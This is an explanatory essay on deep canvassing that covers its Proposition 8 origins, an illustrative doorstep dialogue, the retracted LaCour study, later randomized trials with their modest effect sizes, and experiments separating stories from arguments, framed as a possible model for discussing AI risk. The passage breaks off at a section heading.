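# Deep canvassing and nonjudgmental conversation as a model for discussing AI risk

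## What deep canvassing is and how the conversation runs

Deep canvassing is a structured persuasive conversation that combines open questions, nonjudgmental listening and an exchange of personal stories. It lasts about ten minutes and usually takes place between strangers, at a front door or by phone. Activists in Los Angeles developed it after California voted against same-sex marriage in 2008, and other groups have since used it on transgender rights, immigration, climate change, health care and policing. In randomized trials, it slightly shifted attitudes toward immigrants and transgender people, in some cases for months. That record makes it worth considering for very different subjects, including the danger that advanced AI may pose.

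### From ordinary canvassing to deep canvassing

Canvassing means talking to voters one at a time on behalf of a campaign. Fleischer, Keating and colleagues write in *Deep Canvassing Primer*, an April 2016 guide for organisers, that a conventional doorstep visit lasts under 30 seconds and a good one under two minutes. In both, the canvasser does most of the talking and tells the voter what to think. A deep canvass averages ten minutes, and the voter talks more than the canvasser and draws the conclusion.

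David Fleischer, the organiser most closely associated with deep canvassing, said in The Campaign Workshop's *7 Questions on Deep Canvassing* that a volunteer completes about five deep conversations in a two-hour shift. A campaign that only wants to remind its supporters to vote can knock on far more doors in that time. Conventional campaigns tend to skip voters who oppose them, because polls and focus groups suggest that few are persuadable. Deep canvassers go to the neighbourhoods that voted against them and ask residents why they voted that way.

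The habit goes back to the losing campaign against Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in California and passed in November 2008 by 52% to 48%. Fleischer later led an analysis of that campaign's polls. In *Behind the numbers of Prop. 8* (Los Angeles Times, 2010), he estimated that more than 687,000 voters turned against same-sex marriage in the last six weeks, and that more than 500,000 of them were parents with children at home. The winning side had aimed its television advertisements at these parents, showing a little girl who comes home from school and announces what she has learned about marriage. So the campaign lost much of the support it had counted on because of one line of attack.

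Accounts of when deep canvassing began give dates from 2008 to 2012, but the best evidence points to January 2009. Jean (2010), a staff member at the Los Angeles Gay and Lesbian Center (now the Los Angeles LGBT Center), wrote in *Prop. 8 Lessons* that the center had been talking to people who voted for the ban since that month and had held more than 7,500 face-to-face conversations by August 2010, which rules out 2012. The vote was in 2008, and the idea may date from then too. The Deep Canvass Institute's later history, *Conversations Transforming America*, also places the first canvass in 2009 and adds that the method took two years of trial and error to settle. Fleischer often gets the credit, and he did propose that canvassers talk to the ban's supporters, but the first doorstep conversations took place before he became director of the center's canvassing programme, the Leadership LAB,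 which College Commons' biographical note *David Fleischer* dates to 2010.

The early conversations did not go well. In *How Do You Change Voters' Minds* (The New York Times Magazine, 2016), Benoit Denizet-Lewis reports that the canvassers began with intellectual arguments and appeals to fairness, which Fleischer said "failed miserably". They then tried asking voters about any gay people they knew and about their own marriages. Many voters thought of marriage as the most important thing they had ever done. Once they had talked about it with some feeling, the canvasser could ask whether they would want gay people to have it too. Nobody measured the difference at the time, so we have only the canvassers' impression that talking about marriage moved people when arguments had not.

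### The conversation in order

The script has changed with each subject, but its structure is fairly stable. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes the version that canvassers in Tennessee and California used in 2018 to talk about unauthorized immigrants. The exchange below follows that version, with two invented speakers. Elena, a canvasser, talks with Tom, a voter, about whether people who came to the United States illegally as children should get legal status.

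Elena knocks, gives her name and immediately asks Tom whether he would be for or against. She asks him to put a number on it, from 0 for completely against to 10 for completely in favour, and Tom says 4. Fleischer and colleagues explain that the scale lets people who lean one way show even a little ambivalence, which a yes-or-no question would hide. Tom's 4 means he leans against but sees something in favour, and Elena now wants to know what that is.

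So Elena asks Tom for his reasons on each side. "What puts you at a 4?" Tom says that these people broke the law, and that there is a line for getting in. Elena thanks him for being honest and asks whether he sees any reasons on the other side. "Well," he says, "a kid doesn't pick where his parents take him." Elena disagrees with his remark about the line, but so far she hasn't corrected anything he has said.

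Next comes a story, which researchers call a *narrative*, meaning an account of particular people and events rather than an argument or a statistic. Elena asks whether Tom knows any immigrants, and he mentions a man at work whose papers he has never asked about. She tells him about Luis, a school friend who arrived at three and learned at sixteen, when he wanted a driving licence, that he had no legal status. "He told me on the bus home," she says, "and I had no idea what to say to him." Her reaction matters because canvassers who were not immigrants did best, according to the Immigration Strategic Messaging Project's *Deep Canvass, Deep Change* (2019), when they described what it was like for them to watch a friend or relative go through something, as well as what happened to that person. The project ran the teams that wrote the immigration script.

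The canvasser's story is mainly meant to build rapport and make the voter comfortable enough to tell a story in return; Fleischer and colleagues call it a common misconception that the canvasser's story is the primary ingredient. Elena asks Tom for his story with the question from the 2018 script: "When was a time somebody showed you compassion when you really needed it?" The year the plant closed, he says, his landlady let two months' rent go. "What was that like?" Elena asks. "I'd been dodging her on the stairs," he says. "I thought she was going to throw us out, and she came up with soup."

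The conversation centres on that memory. Psychologists use the term *analogic perspective-taking* for understanding someone else's situation by recalling a similar experience of your own. Tom has never been an immigrant, but he has depended on the goodwill of someone with power over where he lived. Some people refuse to talk about such experiences, but canvassers in the 2018 trial recorded a personal story from 77% of the people who answered the door and were assigned the full version of the conversation.

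Elena leaves it to Tom to draw the parallel. "Does any of that connect, for you, with what we were talking about?" she asks. After a moment he says, "I guess Luis is the one on the stairs." Kalla and Broockman describe this as the canvassers' goal, that people work out what the stories imply and say it aloud, against the view they gave at the start. This is called *self-persuasion*, which means changing one's mind through reasons one has produced and said aloud. The canvassers reported afterwards that it seemed to happen often, but this is only their impression, and they were hoping for it.

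Elena turns to facts and reasons only at this point. "You mentioned the line," she says. "A lot of people think there is one. For many people who came the way Luis did, there's no form to fill in." She adds that she wants the law to change so that Luis, who grew up here, can stay. Ordinary canvassers also correct common misconceptions and give supporting arguments, but deep canvassers do this after they have listened to the voter.

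At the end she asks for the number again. "Six, maybe," says Tom. She asks what changed. "The part about the kid. I said it myself at the start, I just hadn't really thought about it." Her last question has him explain the change in his own words, which the researchers expected would help it last. They did not test this step separately.

Other programmes structure the conversation differently. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Deep Canvassing Handout* (2024), the scale runs from 1 to 10, and the canvasser asks for a second rating straight after the first story. If the rating has changed, the canvasser asks why the new number feels right; if not, the canvasser asks how the story makes the person feel. The canvasser then paraphrases the answer, checks that the paraphrase is accurate, and asks whether the person has ever felt that way. The canvasser ends the conversation by asking for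 a third rating.

Some canvassers also show the voter a short video of the other side's case. This fits Fleischer's finding in the Proposition 8 polls that support collapsed once the opposing advertisements appeared. Volunteers at the Leadership LAB learn to watch for "fake 10s", people who sincerely consider themselves opponents of discrimination but whose position an emotional appeal can still reverse.

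Denizet-Lewis watched Fleischer canvass a woman named Nancy, who rated her support for laws against discrimination toward gay and transgender people at 10. After watching a video of a minister warning about transgender people in public bathrooms, she lowered her rating to 5. She had gay friends but knew nobody who was transgender. Fleischer showed her a photograph of his friend Jackson, a transgender man, and told her about a waiter who had demeaned Jackson. He then asked whether people had ever judged her unfairly. She said she had met with racism in Los Angeles after coming there from Central America. She recounted it flatly and brushed off his questions about how it felt, until he talked about being the odd one out in a small Ohio town. When he asked about her experience again, she said it had felt terrible. A few minutes later she said she saw transgender people as she saw herself, and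 she raised her rating back to 10.

The visit with Nancy illustrates how much the order of the steps matters to canvassers and how often they have to go back a step. It is weak evidence that she changed her mind, because she gave her last number to a friendly man on her doorstep who plainly hoped for a high one. Other visits fail. After one canvass, the LAB's project manager, Ella Barrett, told Denizet-Lewis about a series of people she could not persuade, including a social worker who insisted that being transgender was a mental illness.

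### What canvassers are told not to do

The first rule is not to argue. *Canvassing Best Practices*, a local party's handout for its volunteers, tells them never to debate, because their job is to get voters to open up about their experiences. The script does include arguments, but Elena gives Tom a fact about the law and her own reasons only once, near the end. She does not contest his reasons one by one or press him when he holds on to them.

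The second rule is to pass no judgment, even when a voter says something hostile about the people the canvasser has come to speak for. *Nonjudgmental listening*, which some researchers call high-quality listening, means asking for a person's view with interest and expressing no negative judgment of it. It does not require agreeing or pretending to agree. Volunteers for the immigration canvass were told in training to make clear that "we're curious about their honest experience, whatever it is". This is a lot to ask of a canvasser who is an undocumented immigrant. The Immigration Strategic Messaging Project found that canvassers directly affected by immigration policy felt a particular power and a particular pain in these conversations, and it urged organisers to recruit them only with informed and enthusiastic consent.

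Canvassers also learn not to make assumptions about voters. One trainer told the Leadership LAB's volunteers that they couldn't judge the person inside by a crucifix on the door, or by age or race. Canvassers are also taught not to ask whether the voter has a few minutes, since most people will take the chance to say no. "Just dive in," another trainer advised. This is an ordinary sales technique, and it fits a little awkwardly with the respect for voters that the rest of the training is meant to teach.

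### Two months of preparation

Most volunteers don't find any of this natural, and getting the script right takes longer than training them. The three community organisations that canvassed on immigration in 2018 had never tried to reduce prejudice through conversation. They spent about two months preparing, including about six weeks testing approaches and prompts with voters who were not part of the study. The group leaders compared notes on regular calls, joined by Kalla and Broockman and a team from the New Conversation Initiative, an organisation run by Leadership LAB veterans.

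The teams went out two to four times a week, in precincts where on average about half of the voters had chosen Donald Trump, and revised the script after each outing, going through 25 versions. They had the most trouble finding a question that would remind voters of an experience relevant to an immigrant's life. They asked voters about making hard decisions for their families, money, second chances, needing financial help, feeling like an outsider, fear, and needing refuge. The question about compassion worked better than any of these seven.

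Canvassers tried a prompt very close to the final one, asking voters about a time when they showed compassion to someone else. They dropped it because they judged that it produced less understanding of what unauthorized immigrants go through. This is probably because a voter who remembers giving help sees the immigrant from the helper's position, while a voter who remembers receiving help remembers needing it. If Elena had used the discarded prompt, Tom might have told her about lending money to his brother, which would not have made him think about being on the stairs.

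The teams chose between prompts by discussing what they had seen at the doors. They did not randomly assign voters to different prompts, so the compassion prompt is the best these canvassers found for this subject, and there could well be a better one that nobody tried. A group with a new subject would therefore need to look for its own prompt rather than simply borrow this one.

On the day of a canvass, volunteers at the Leadership LAB had two hours of training. They watched clips of earlier doorstep conversations, which the staff study closely, and saw experienced members act out awkward openings, including one with a busy voter. After the canvass, they met again to report what had happened. Nearly every description of the method includes this kind of debriefing, and Commons Library's *Deep Canvassing to Counter Disinformation* gives it three uses: it consolidates the canvassers' skills,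 helps them deal with hard encounters and informs the next revision of the script. Fleischer estimates that an organisation new to deep canvassing may need six months or more to learn it, with at least three full-time organisers and ideally some 200 volunteers. The immigration groups learned it faster, but they had experienced people helping them.

### Why it might work

Kalla and Broockman draw on earlier work in psychology to argue that people resist persuasion because giving way threatens their self-image. Changing their minds means admitting they were wrong. The old view may also support something else they value. For example, a loyal party member who concedes that the party has a policy wrong loses some of the self-esteem that came with membership. People also dislike seeing themselves as easy to influence, because it makes them feel open to manipulation. This concern for autonomy can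 lead someone to reject a claim they would have accepted from a book.

If that is right, condemnation is one of the worst ways to change someone's mind, because the person would have to accept the insult along with the argument. Kalla and Broockman give the example of Hillary Clinton, who in 2016 described many of Trump's supporters as a "basket of deplorables". Trump's campaign put the remark in its advertisements so that anyone who was wavering would hear that changing sides implied accepting the insult. In a laboratory, psychologists can lower the threat by, for example, having people write an essay about qualities they value in themselves before they read an opposing argument. Canvassers can't ask for an essay on a doorstep, but the researchers thought that telling stories and listening without judgment would have a similar effect.

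On this account, stories help because people resist them less. People can tell that an argument is meant to persuade them, and its explicit claim invites an explicit reply. Someone who hears that immigrants are only a small share of the population might reply that they will still compete for jobs. It is much harder to think of a reply to the story about Luis on the bus. Listeners also become absorbed in a story and think less critically while it lasts. This makes stories effective against unreasonable resistance, but they would work equally well against reasonable resistance.

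Listening is supposed to help by removing the threat. When a canvasser asks for someone's view and does not criticise it, the canvasser treats that person as worth hearing, and the person has less to defend when the canvasser's own view comes up. The two parts of the method combine in self-persuasion. People feel least threatened by their own opinions, so if Tom finds his own reason to move from 4 to 6, he can do so without conceding to Elena or feeling that anyone talked him into it.

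The account is plausible, but most of its support comes from laboratory studies of the separate parts. Field trials show whether the whole conversation changes attitudes, but they cannot isolate the mental process behind the change. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) emphasized taking another person's perspective, but three years later they emphasized exchanging stories without judgment. How much the listening contributes is still disputed. Fleischer and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, cognitive dissonance, which here means the discomfort of having stated an opinion and then described an experience that conflicts with it.

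### A different kind of belief

AI catastrophe risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. It is a forecast on which well-informed people disagree. Some think such an outcome is likely enough to justify drastic precautions, while others think it is remote or badly defined. A person can doubt the risk without being prejudiced against anyone.

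Some of the theory should still apply to AI risk, since people dislike admitting error and feeling manipulated whatever the subject. The central part of the immigration script is harder to transfer. Tom could recall a time when he was in roughly Luis's position, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and a memory of kindness has no obvious bearing on how probable one is. Whether a method that campaigners built to reduce prejudice can help people discuss a disputed forecast depends partly on how much it reduces prejudice.

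## How well it works: the retracted study, the trials and the size of the effects

The first paper to measure the effects of deep canvassing reported that they were large and lasting, but its data were fake. Later trials, most of them run by the people who exposed the fraud, found real but mostly small effects. In the best-documented trial, the conversations increased support for a typical policy of the kind the canvassers favoured by a few people for every hundred who answered the door.

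### The retracted study

Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University, published *When Contact Changes Minds* in the journal Science in December 2014. The paper was about the Los Angeles LGBT Center's canvassing on same-sex marriage. LaCour (2015) summarised the study under the same title in a public registry of trials. Supposedly, 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers had talked with 972 voters, for 22 minutes on average. The study reported that both groups of canvassers increased support for same-sex marriage, but that only the gay canvassers' effect lasted. That effect was reportedly still present after nine months and had spread to other people in the voters' households.

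Researchers register a trial in advance so that others can check the analysis against the plan. LaCour registered this one on 24 January 2015, six weeks after the paper came out, but few people noticed. The paper got a lot of admiring coverage, and campaigners for gay rights used it as a template.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla also admired the study and wanted to extend it. They launched a pilot on 6 May 2015, and noticeably fewer people agreed to take their survey than LaCour and Green had reported. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) gives a day-by-day account of what followed. On 15 May, Broockman and Kalla contacted the firm they believed had run the original survey, hoping to learn how it had recruited so many people. The firm did not know the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and said it could not have done much of the recruiting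 the paper described. They went back to LaCour's data the same day. Two days later they sent Green a report, written with the Yale political scientist Peter Aronow, and on 19 May Green asked *Science* to retract the paper.

The main problem was in the responses to the "feeling thermometer", which asks people to rate a group from 0 to 100. LaCour claimed to have recruited two separate samples in Los Angeles County. Yet the first ratings in both samples had the same distribution as those in a 2012 national survey that LaCour had access to. A standard statistical test could not tell them apart, but it easily distinguished LaCour's ratings from those in other surveys that used the question, and even from those of the Californians in the national survey.

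The later ratings were even stranger. Real people answer this question erratically, and many of them answer exactly 50. In one of LaCour's control groups, 231 of 1,203 people answered 50 in the first survey, but only 34 of 1,039 did in the second. The people who had first answered 50 now gave ratings that formed a bell curve around it, and nobody in the group had changed their rating by an unexpectedly large amount. Copying the national survey's answers and adding random noise could produce this pattern. Broockman and colleagues did this with a few lines of code and could not distinguish the resulting ratings from LaCour's.

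They said that no single irregularity proved anything. Together with the survey firm's denial, though, the irregularities make an innocent explanation unlikely. LaCour denied the accusation but said he could not disprove it because the original data no longer existed, according to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice study says*. Science retracted the paper on 28 May 2015.

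After six years of canvassing, nobody knew whether it worked. When people suggested actually running the study, Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia, replied that activists had better uses for their time and money than an idea that 900 papers contradicted and "whose only claim to plausibility was a made-up experiment". The number came from Green, who had said that he and his colleagues had read 900 papers without seeing anyone change people's views so lastingly.

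Gelman admitted in 2016, on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, that Broockman and Kalla had proved him wrong. By then he also doubted that the 900 papers had been relevant. The psychologist Betsy Levy Paluck had pointed out that only about 11% of the hundreds of recent studies on reducing prejudice tested effects in the real world. Most of these studies had not tested whether a doorstep conversation could change someone's attitude, so they could hardly show that it would fail. The fake study gave no reason to believe or disbelieve its conclusion.

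### How a real trial works

Broockman and Kalla ran their trial in Miami in June 2015, a month after the retraction. The county had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and local activists who feared a backlash went out to talk to voters about transgender people, with help from the Los Angeles LGBT Center. The trial was a *field experiment*, a randomized trial run in the real setting. It closely resembles the well-designed study that LaCour had described but not carried out.

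Broockman and Kalla (2016) first wrote to 68,378 registered voters to invite them to take an online survey, presented as the first in a series about public opinion. Only a few of its dozens of questions were about transgender people, and nothing in it suggested that anyone would come to the door. This guards against a *demand effect*, a false result that occurs when people give the answer they think the questioner wants. People who don't connect the survey with the canvasser have less reason to choose answers that would please the canvasser.

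Of those invited, 1,825 people completed the survey. The researchers then randomly assigned each household to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. They assigned whole households because people in the recycling group might otherwise have heard about the other conversation from someone they lived with.

The chat about recycling is a *placebo conversation*, a short talk on an unrelated subject, used to find comparable people who also answered the door. Canvassers never reach most of the people on their list, so comparing everyone in the two groups would have made the effect hard to detect. Comparing the people who talked about transgender rights with everyone in the other group could have been misleading, because people who open the door may differ from those who don't. In this well-known trial, 501 people answered the door across the two groups, and only about half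 of them were assigned a deep canvass.

The researchers invited these 501 people to take further surveys 3 days, 3 weeks, 6 weeks and 3 months after the visit, and 385 answered the last one.

In every follow-up, people assigned the deep conversation were more accepting of transgender people than those who had discussed recycling. They rated transgender people about 10 points higher on the feeling thermometer. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The conversation worked on both registered Democrats and Republicans. It worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender, whereas LaCour had claimed that only gay canvassers had a lasting effect.

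The results on the anti-discrimination law are less convincing, because Broockman and Kalla changed the survey question after the first two follow-ups found no difference in support between the groups. They suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", which the canvassers had explained to the others. From the six-week survey on, they defined the word in the question, and a gap of 0.36 points appeared on a scale from −3 to +3. They had written down their suspicion before they ran that survey, which makes it more credible than an explanation they thought of afterwards.

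They then showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained, at 0.40 points immediately afterwards and 0.30 at three months. For these two results they used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the expected direction and so require weaker evidence. Both results would narrowly miss statistical significance on the usual two-tailed test. The researchers also filed their first analysis plan after collecting data but before comparing the groups. The Miami trial is good evidence that the conversations changed feelings toward transgender people and weaker evidence that they changed support for the law.

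### Three larger trials

The inventors of the method worked alongside the volunteers in Miami. For the next three trials, Kalla and Broockman worked with seven organisations that had never tried to reduce prejudice this way. The 2018 immigration trial used the script that Elena follows with Tom. The other two trials concerned transgender people. Canvassers went door to door in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale for one, and callers phoned people in the same four areas whom the canvassers had not reached at home for the other.

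Many people drop out of such a trial. For the immigration trial, the researchers sent 217,600 invitations, and 7,870 people, or 3.6%, took the first survey. They assigned a third of these people to the full conversation, a third to a shortened version without the stories, and a third to a placebo lasting about a minute. Canvassers reached 2,374 people across the three groups. About a week after the visit, 1,578 of them answered a survey, and 1,384 answered the last survey, on average four and a half months after the visit. The researchers sent about 92 invitations for each person reached and 157 for each person who answered the last survey.

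Those who stayed were slightly older, whiter and more politically active than the invited voters as a whole. When the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, the effects were usually a little larger. But weighting can only correct for characteristics in the voter records, and those don't include willingness to listen to a stranger, which may be unusually high among people who answer a letter from an unknown survey and then open the door to a canvasser they don't know.

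The table gives the main result of each trial as an *effect size* (d), the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. For the immigration trial, it includes only the result for the full conversation.

| Trial | People reached, including placebo | Last follow-up | Intent-to-treat effect (d) | Complier effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami, at the door | 501 | 3 months | 0.16 | 0.22 |
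| Immigrants, Tennessee and California, at the door | 2,374 | 3–6 months | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Transgender people, four areas, at the door | 1,858 | 1 month | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, four areas, by phone | 2,637 | 1 month | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The three later trials included 6,869 people in total, again counting those who only had a placebo conversation. Canvassers in the four-area doorstep trial used two versions of the conversation, both built around a video, and each version had an effect of 0.08.

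In the immigration trial, the effect on support for policies that favour immigrants was 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 in the final survey. The dip at one month is probably noise. The effect on prejudice in the same surveys was 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05, and the last was not quite statistically significant. Any fading therefore seems to have happened early. The claim that deep canvassing works for months rests on this trial and the one in Miami, since measurement in the other two ended after a month.

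### What an effect of 0.08 means

Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres. If some treatment made men taller by d = 0.08, it would add about half a centimetre, which nobody would notice in any one man. In the same way, an average person in the immigration trial who was assigned the full conversation ended up more favourable than about 53% of the placebo group, where no effect at all would have meant 50%. In Miami the figure was about 56%. (Both figures assume that attitudes follow a bell curve.)

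These averages include people who barely took part. The *intent-to-treat effect* is the average effect on everyone assigned to the conversation and reached, including those who broke it off. If Elena gives her name and Tom shuts the door, he still counts. The *complier effect* is the estimated effect on those who entered the conversation, which Kalla and Broockman defined as giving at least a first rating.

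One can be calculated from the other. Let p be the share of people who entered the conversation, and assume that it had no effect at all on the rest. Then:

intent-to-treat effect = p × complier effect + (1 − p) × 0

and therefore:

complier effect = intent-to-treat effect ÷ p

The figures for the immigration trial, 0.08 and 0.12, imply that p was about two-thirds. Out of 100 people who came to the door, roughly 67 moved by an average of 0.12 and the other 33 did not move, so the average across all 100 was 0.08.

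The same sum puts the phone trial in a better light. Its effect was only half as large as at the door, but there p was about a half. The people who stayed on the line long enough to give a rating moved by 0.08, close to the 0.10 of the doorstep trial in the same areas. Most of the apparent weakness of the phone comes from how easily people can hang up. (The published effects are rounded to two decimals, so these shares are rough.)

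Someone planning a canvass should use the intent-to-treat effect, because some people will always break off. The complier effect is more relevant to a conversation with a friend who has already agreed to talk, but the people who entered the conversation chose to do so and may have been easier to persuade. The calculation also assumes that those who broke off were unaffected, though a few of them may have been annoyed enough to harden their views.

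In Kalla and Broockman's immigration trial, the average person in the placebo group strongly supported 29% of the pro-immigrant policies in the surveys, and the average person assigned the full conversation strongly supported 33%. On one policy, legal status for people who were brought to the country illegally as children and had finished high school there, strong support rose by 4.7 percentage points.

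The share of policies that people supported at all, strongly or not, rose by only 2.2 points. If the conversations did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. Since strong support rose by 4 points and total support by only 2.2, lukewarm support must have fallen, so part of the gain in strong support came from people who already agreed becoming firmer.

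A gain of 2.2 points means one additional supporter of a typical policy for every 45 people who answer the door. About 70% of those reached in this trial completed the whole conversation, so each additional supporter takes about 32 full conversations. At Fleischer's rate of five in a two-hour shift, one volunteer would need about 13 hours for these, not counting training or debriefing. This is a rough estimate based on an uncertain figure. Kalla and Broockman warn that a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to change public opinion detectably.

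They had not preregistered the analyses that gave these percentages, which they calculated later to illustrate the size of the effect. They had preregistered the survey indices, the statistical method and the background variables they would adjust for, but not a way to combine the surveys from different months. They chose a simple average, which produced the d of 0.08. I would not worry much about the average, since the separate surveys show effects in the same direction. I would be more cautious about the percentages, because they depend on where one draws the line between supporting a policy and supporting it strongly.

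### How firm the record is

The later effects at the door were half the size of the one in Miami. Kalla and Broockman think this is mainly because the later groups had less experience. Before the two later trials about transgender people, they had written that inexperienced groups would make the conditions much less favourable. They add that views on immigration may be more settled than views on transgender people. Chance is another possible explanation. The Miami trial, with 501 people, was too small to measure an effect of this size precisely, and the first study of a method often overestimates its effect. For a new programme, 0.08 is the safer figure to plan with.

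The same two researchers ran all four trials. The Gill Foundation, which supports gay and transgender causes, funded the Miami trial and helped fund the later ones. Neither researcher was paid for the Miami study or belonged to the groups that canvassed there. They have published their data, so anyone can examine their work as they examined LaCour's. That makes fraud unlikely, but it does not replace trials by other researchers.

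Demand effects are harder to rule out. People may have learned at the door what a decent person is supposed to think and repeated it in the surveys. Kalla and Broockman checked respondents' comments and asked the canvassers for signs that anyone had connected the surveys with the canvass, and found none. Their best reply is that the shortened immigration conversation had no detectable effect, although it also made clear what the canvassers wanted to hear. Someone who still gives the "decent" answer four months later, in a survey that looks anonymous, has arguably changed their attitude. The trials did not measure behavior, such as how people vote or treat immigrants.

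When Gelman admitted his mistake, he raised another doubt. The canvassers might have been "pushing at an open door", because opinion on transgender rights was new and already changing fast, and some of the people they persuaded might soon have changed their minds anyway. He suggested that the method might fail on abortion, where opinion had been steady for decades. The immigration trial is evidence against his doubt, because views on immigration are old and strong. But he may have been right about abortion. Kalla and Broockman mention an earlier experiment in which door-to-door canvassing on abortion failed to persuade people, and they take it as a sign that some stories do not work on some topics.

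The most useful outside test is a preregistered, placebo-controlled trial reported in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, 2025). Canvassers discussed a proposal to reduce the jail population of Los Angeles County. According to Brock-Petroshius's dissertation, a community organisation held more than 1,400 conversations with voters in majority-white neighbourhoods. Half of the canvassers' conversations dealt openly with racism against Black people in the legal system, and half left race out.

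A week later, both versions had increased support for reducing the jail population. But the effects were much less durable than those in Miami. They were limited both after people had seen an opposing message and six months after the conversation. In the trials about transgender people, by contrast, an opposing advertisement barely changed the effect.

It is hard to say why the results differ. The counter-message came from the Sheriff's department, which many voters may trust more on crime than they trust a campaign advertisement. It also came two months after the canvass, so the passage of time could explain part of the loss at that point. Jail policy may also be a harder subject, because a voter who sympathises with prisoners can still fear crime.

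The published comparison of the two scripts also changed between reports. An earlier conference summary, *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes* (Brock-Petroshius, 2024), reported that only the version without race raised support for reducing the jail population after a week, and that only the version about racism did so after the counter-message. In the 2025 paper, both versions worked at one week. The trial is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the scripts, but it does support a short-term effect, found by other researchers working on another subject.

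Two other teams have tested the method with software in place of the canvasser. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with a language model about immigration or about smartphones. Prejudice was lower in the immigration group (d = 0.12), but this was measured immediately after the conversation, when almost any effect is at its largest. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, adapted the original scripts about transgender people for an automated agent on social media. They found a positive effect after statistical adjustment, but people dropped out of the two groups at different rates, and under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts, the researchers could not rule out an effect of zero. Neither study provides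 much evidence about human canvassers, though both fit with the idea that the content of the conversation matters.

### Compared with ordinary campaigning

An effect of 0.08 looks better beside what campaigns usually achieve. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier experiments with nine new ones they ran with a national canvassing organisation. In the last two months before a general election, the letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements that campaigns used to win votes for a candidate had essentially no effect on average. From the earlier experiments, their best guess was that contact persuades one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they could justify was one in 175.

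In the nine new experiments, canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. The canvassers showed some interest in the voters but still supplied the reasons themselves. Nearly all of these experiments found no effect on which candidate voters chose by election day either.

Ordinary canvassing on ballot measures has persuaded people about as much as deep canvassing did on immigration. Ballot measures are a better comparison than general elections because the deep canvassing trials asked about policies and groups of people. In a general election, the ballot names each candidate's party, and most voters follow their party whatever a canvasser tells them, while ballot measures carry no party labels. Ordinary contact about ballot measures persuaded people by about 3.2 percentage points on average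 among those it reached. Deep canvassing on immigration raised support for the average policy by 2.2 points, or about 3.3 if one divides by the two-thirds who entered the conversation.

Immigration was a harder subject than a ballot measure, though, because voters often know little about a measure before a campaign tells them about it, while most Americans had heard plenty about immigration by the autumn of 2018. The usual facts and arguments alone had no detectable effect on views about immigration. *Pounding the Pavement* (Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary canvassing against campaign finance reform may even have strengthened voters' support for it.

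Deep canvassing also differs from ordinary campaigning in how long its effects last. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the result immediately, the contact often seemed to have persuaded people, by about 2 points on average. In the experiments that measured again later, the effect had disappeared. In Miami and in the immigration trial, researchers could still find effects three or four months later, which is more remarkable than the size of those effects.

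## Which parts change minds: listening, stories or arguments

Researchers have tested which parts of a deep canvass change minds by varying them one or two at a time. Their results could help a group with few volunteers decide which parts to drop. In these studies, stories about the people concerned worked well, at least when the aim was to reduce prejudice, and listening mattered much less than canvassers believe. Facts and arguments work badly in door-to-door canvassing but very well in typed conversations with AI systems.

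### Taking out the stories

The first test was the shortened conversation that Kalla and Broockman included in the 2018 immigration trial. Canvassers asked voters for their view and the considerations on each side, corrected common misconceptions, and explained their own support for the policy. They left out the stories about immigrants they knew and the question about compassion, which made the conversation roughly a polite version of an ordinary canvass. In that version, Elena would have gone straight from Tom's remark about a kid not picking where his parents take him to her point about the line.

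Averaged over all the surveys, the shortened conversation had an effect of d = 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the full one. If the shortened conversation had no effect, chance would produce a result at least that far from zero about 27% of the time. Detecting an effect for only one of the conversations doesn't prove that their effects differ, so the researchers also compared the two directly. The gap was 0.06, and chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 1% of the time. In the last survey, the gap was still 0.07 on policy but had shrunk to 0.03 on prejudice, which is too small for a trial of this size to distinguish from zero.

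Arguments may still have some effect. Based on the published figures, a true effect of about 0.05 would also fit the data, which is more than half the effect of the full conversation. But a campaign that used only arguments would depend on an effect that, if it exists, was too small to detect in 2,374 conversations.

A more serious difficulty is that Kalla and Broockman removed more than the stories. The part they cut, which they call the "non-judgmental exchange of narratives", includes the canvasser's story, the voter's story and the sympathetic listening that goes with them. Cutting it also shortened the average conversation from 11 minutes to 5. The researchers could have filled the gap with more arguments, but then a failure might have been due to those particular arguments. So the trial shows that something in those six minutes mattered, but not whether it was hearing a story, telling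 one, being listened to, or simply spending longer with a friendly visitor.

The doorstep trial about transgender people narrows this down a little. In both versions of the conversation, canvassers showed voters a phone video in which a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet until other customers stepped in. In one version, canvasser and voter also exchanged personal stories, while in the other they only discussed the video. The canvassers mostly kept to the plan. Once a conversation had begun, voters told a personal story 69% of the time in the first version and 12% in the second.

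The two versions did equally well, although the conversations with the video alone were nearly three minutes shorter on average. This is evidence against length as the explanation, and it suggests that voters don't need to recall a parallel experience of their own. But the comparison is imprecise, and the researchers say they cannot rule out a meaningful difference between the versions. Canvassers also listened without judging in both versions, so the trial didn't test the effect of listening.

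### Whose story it is

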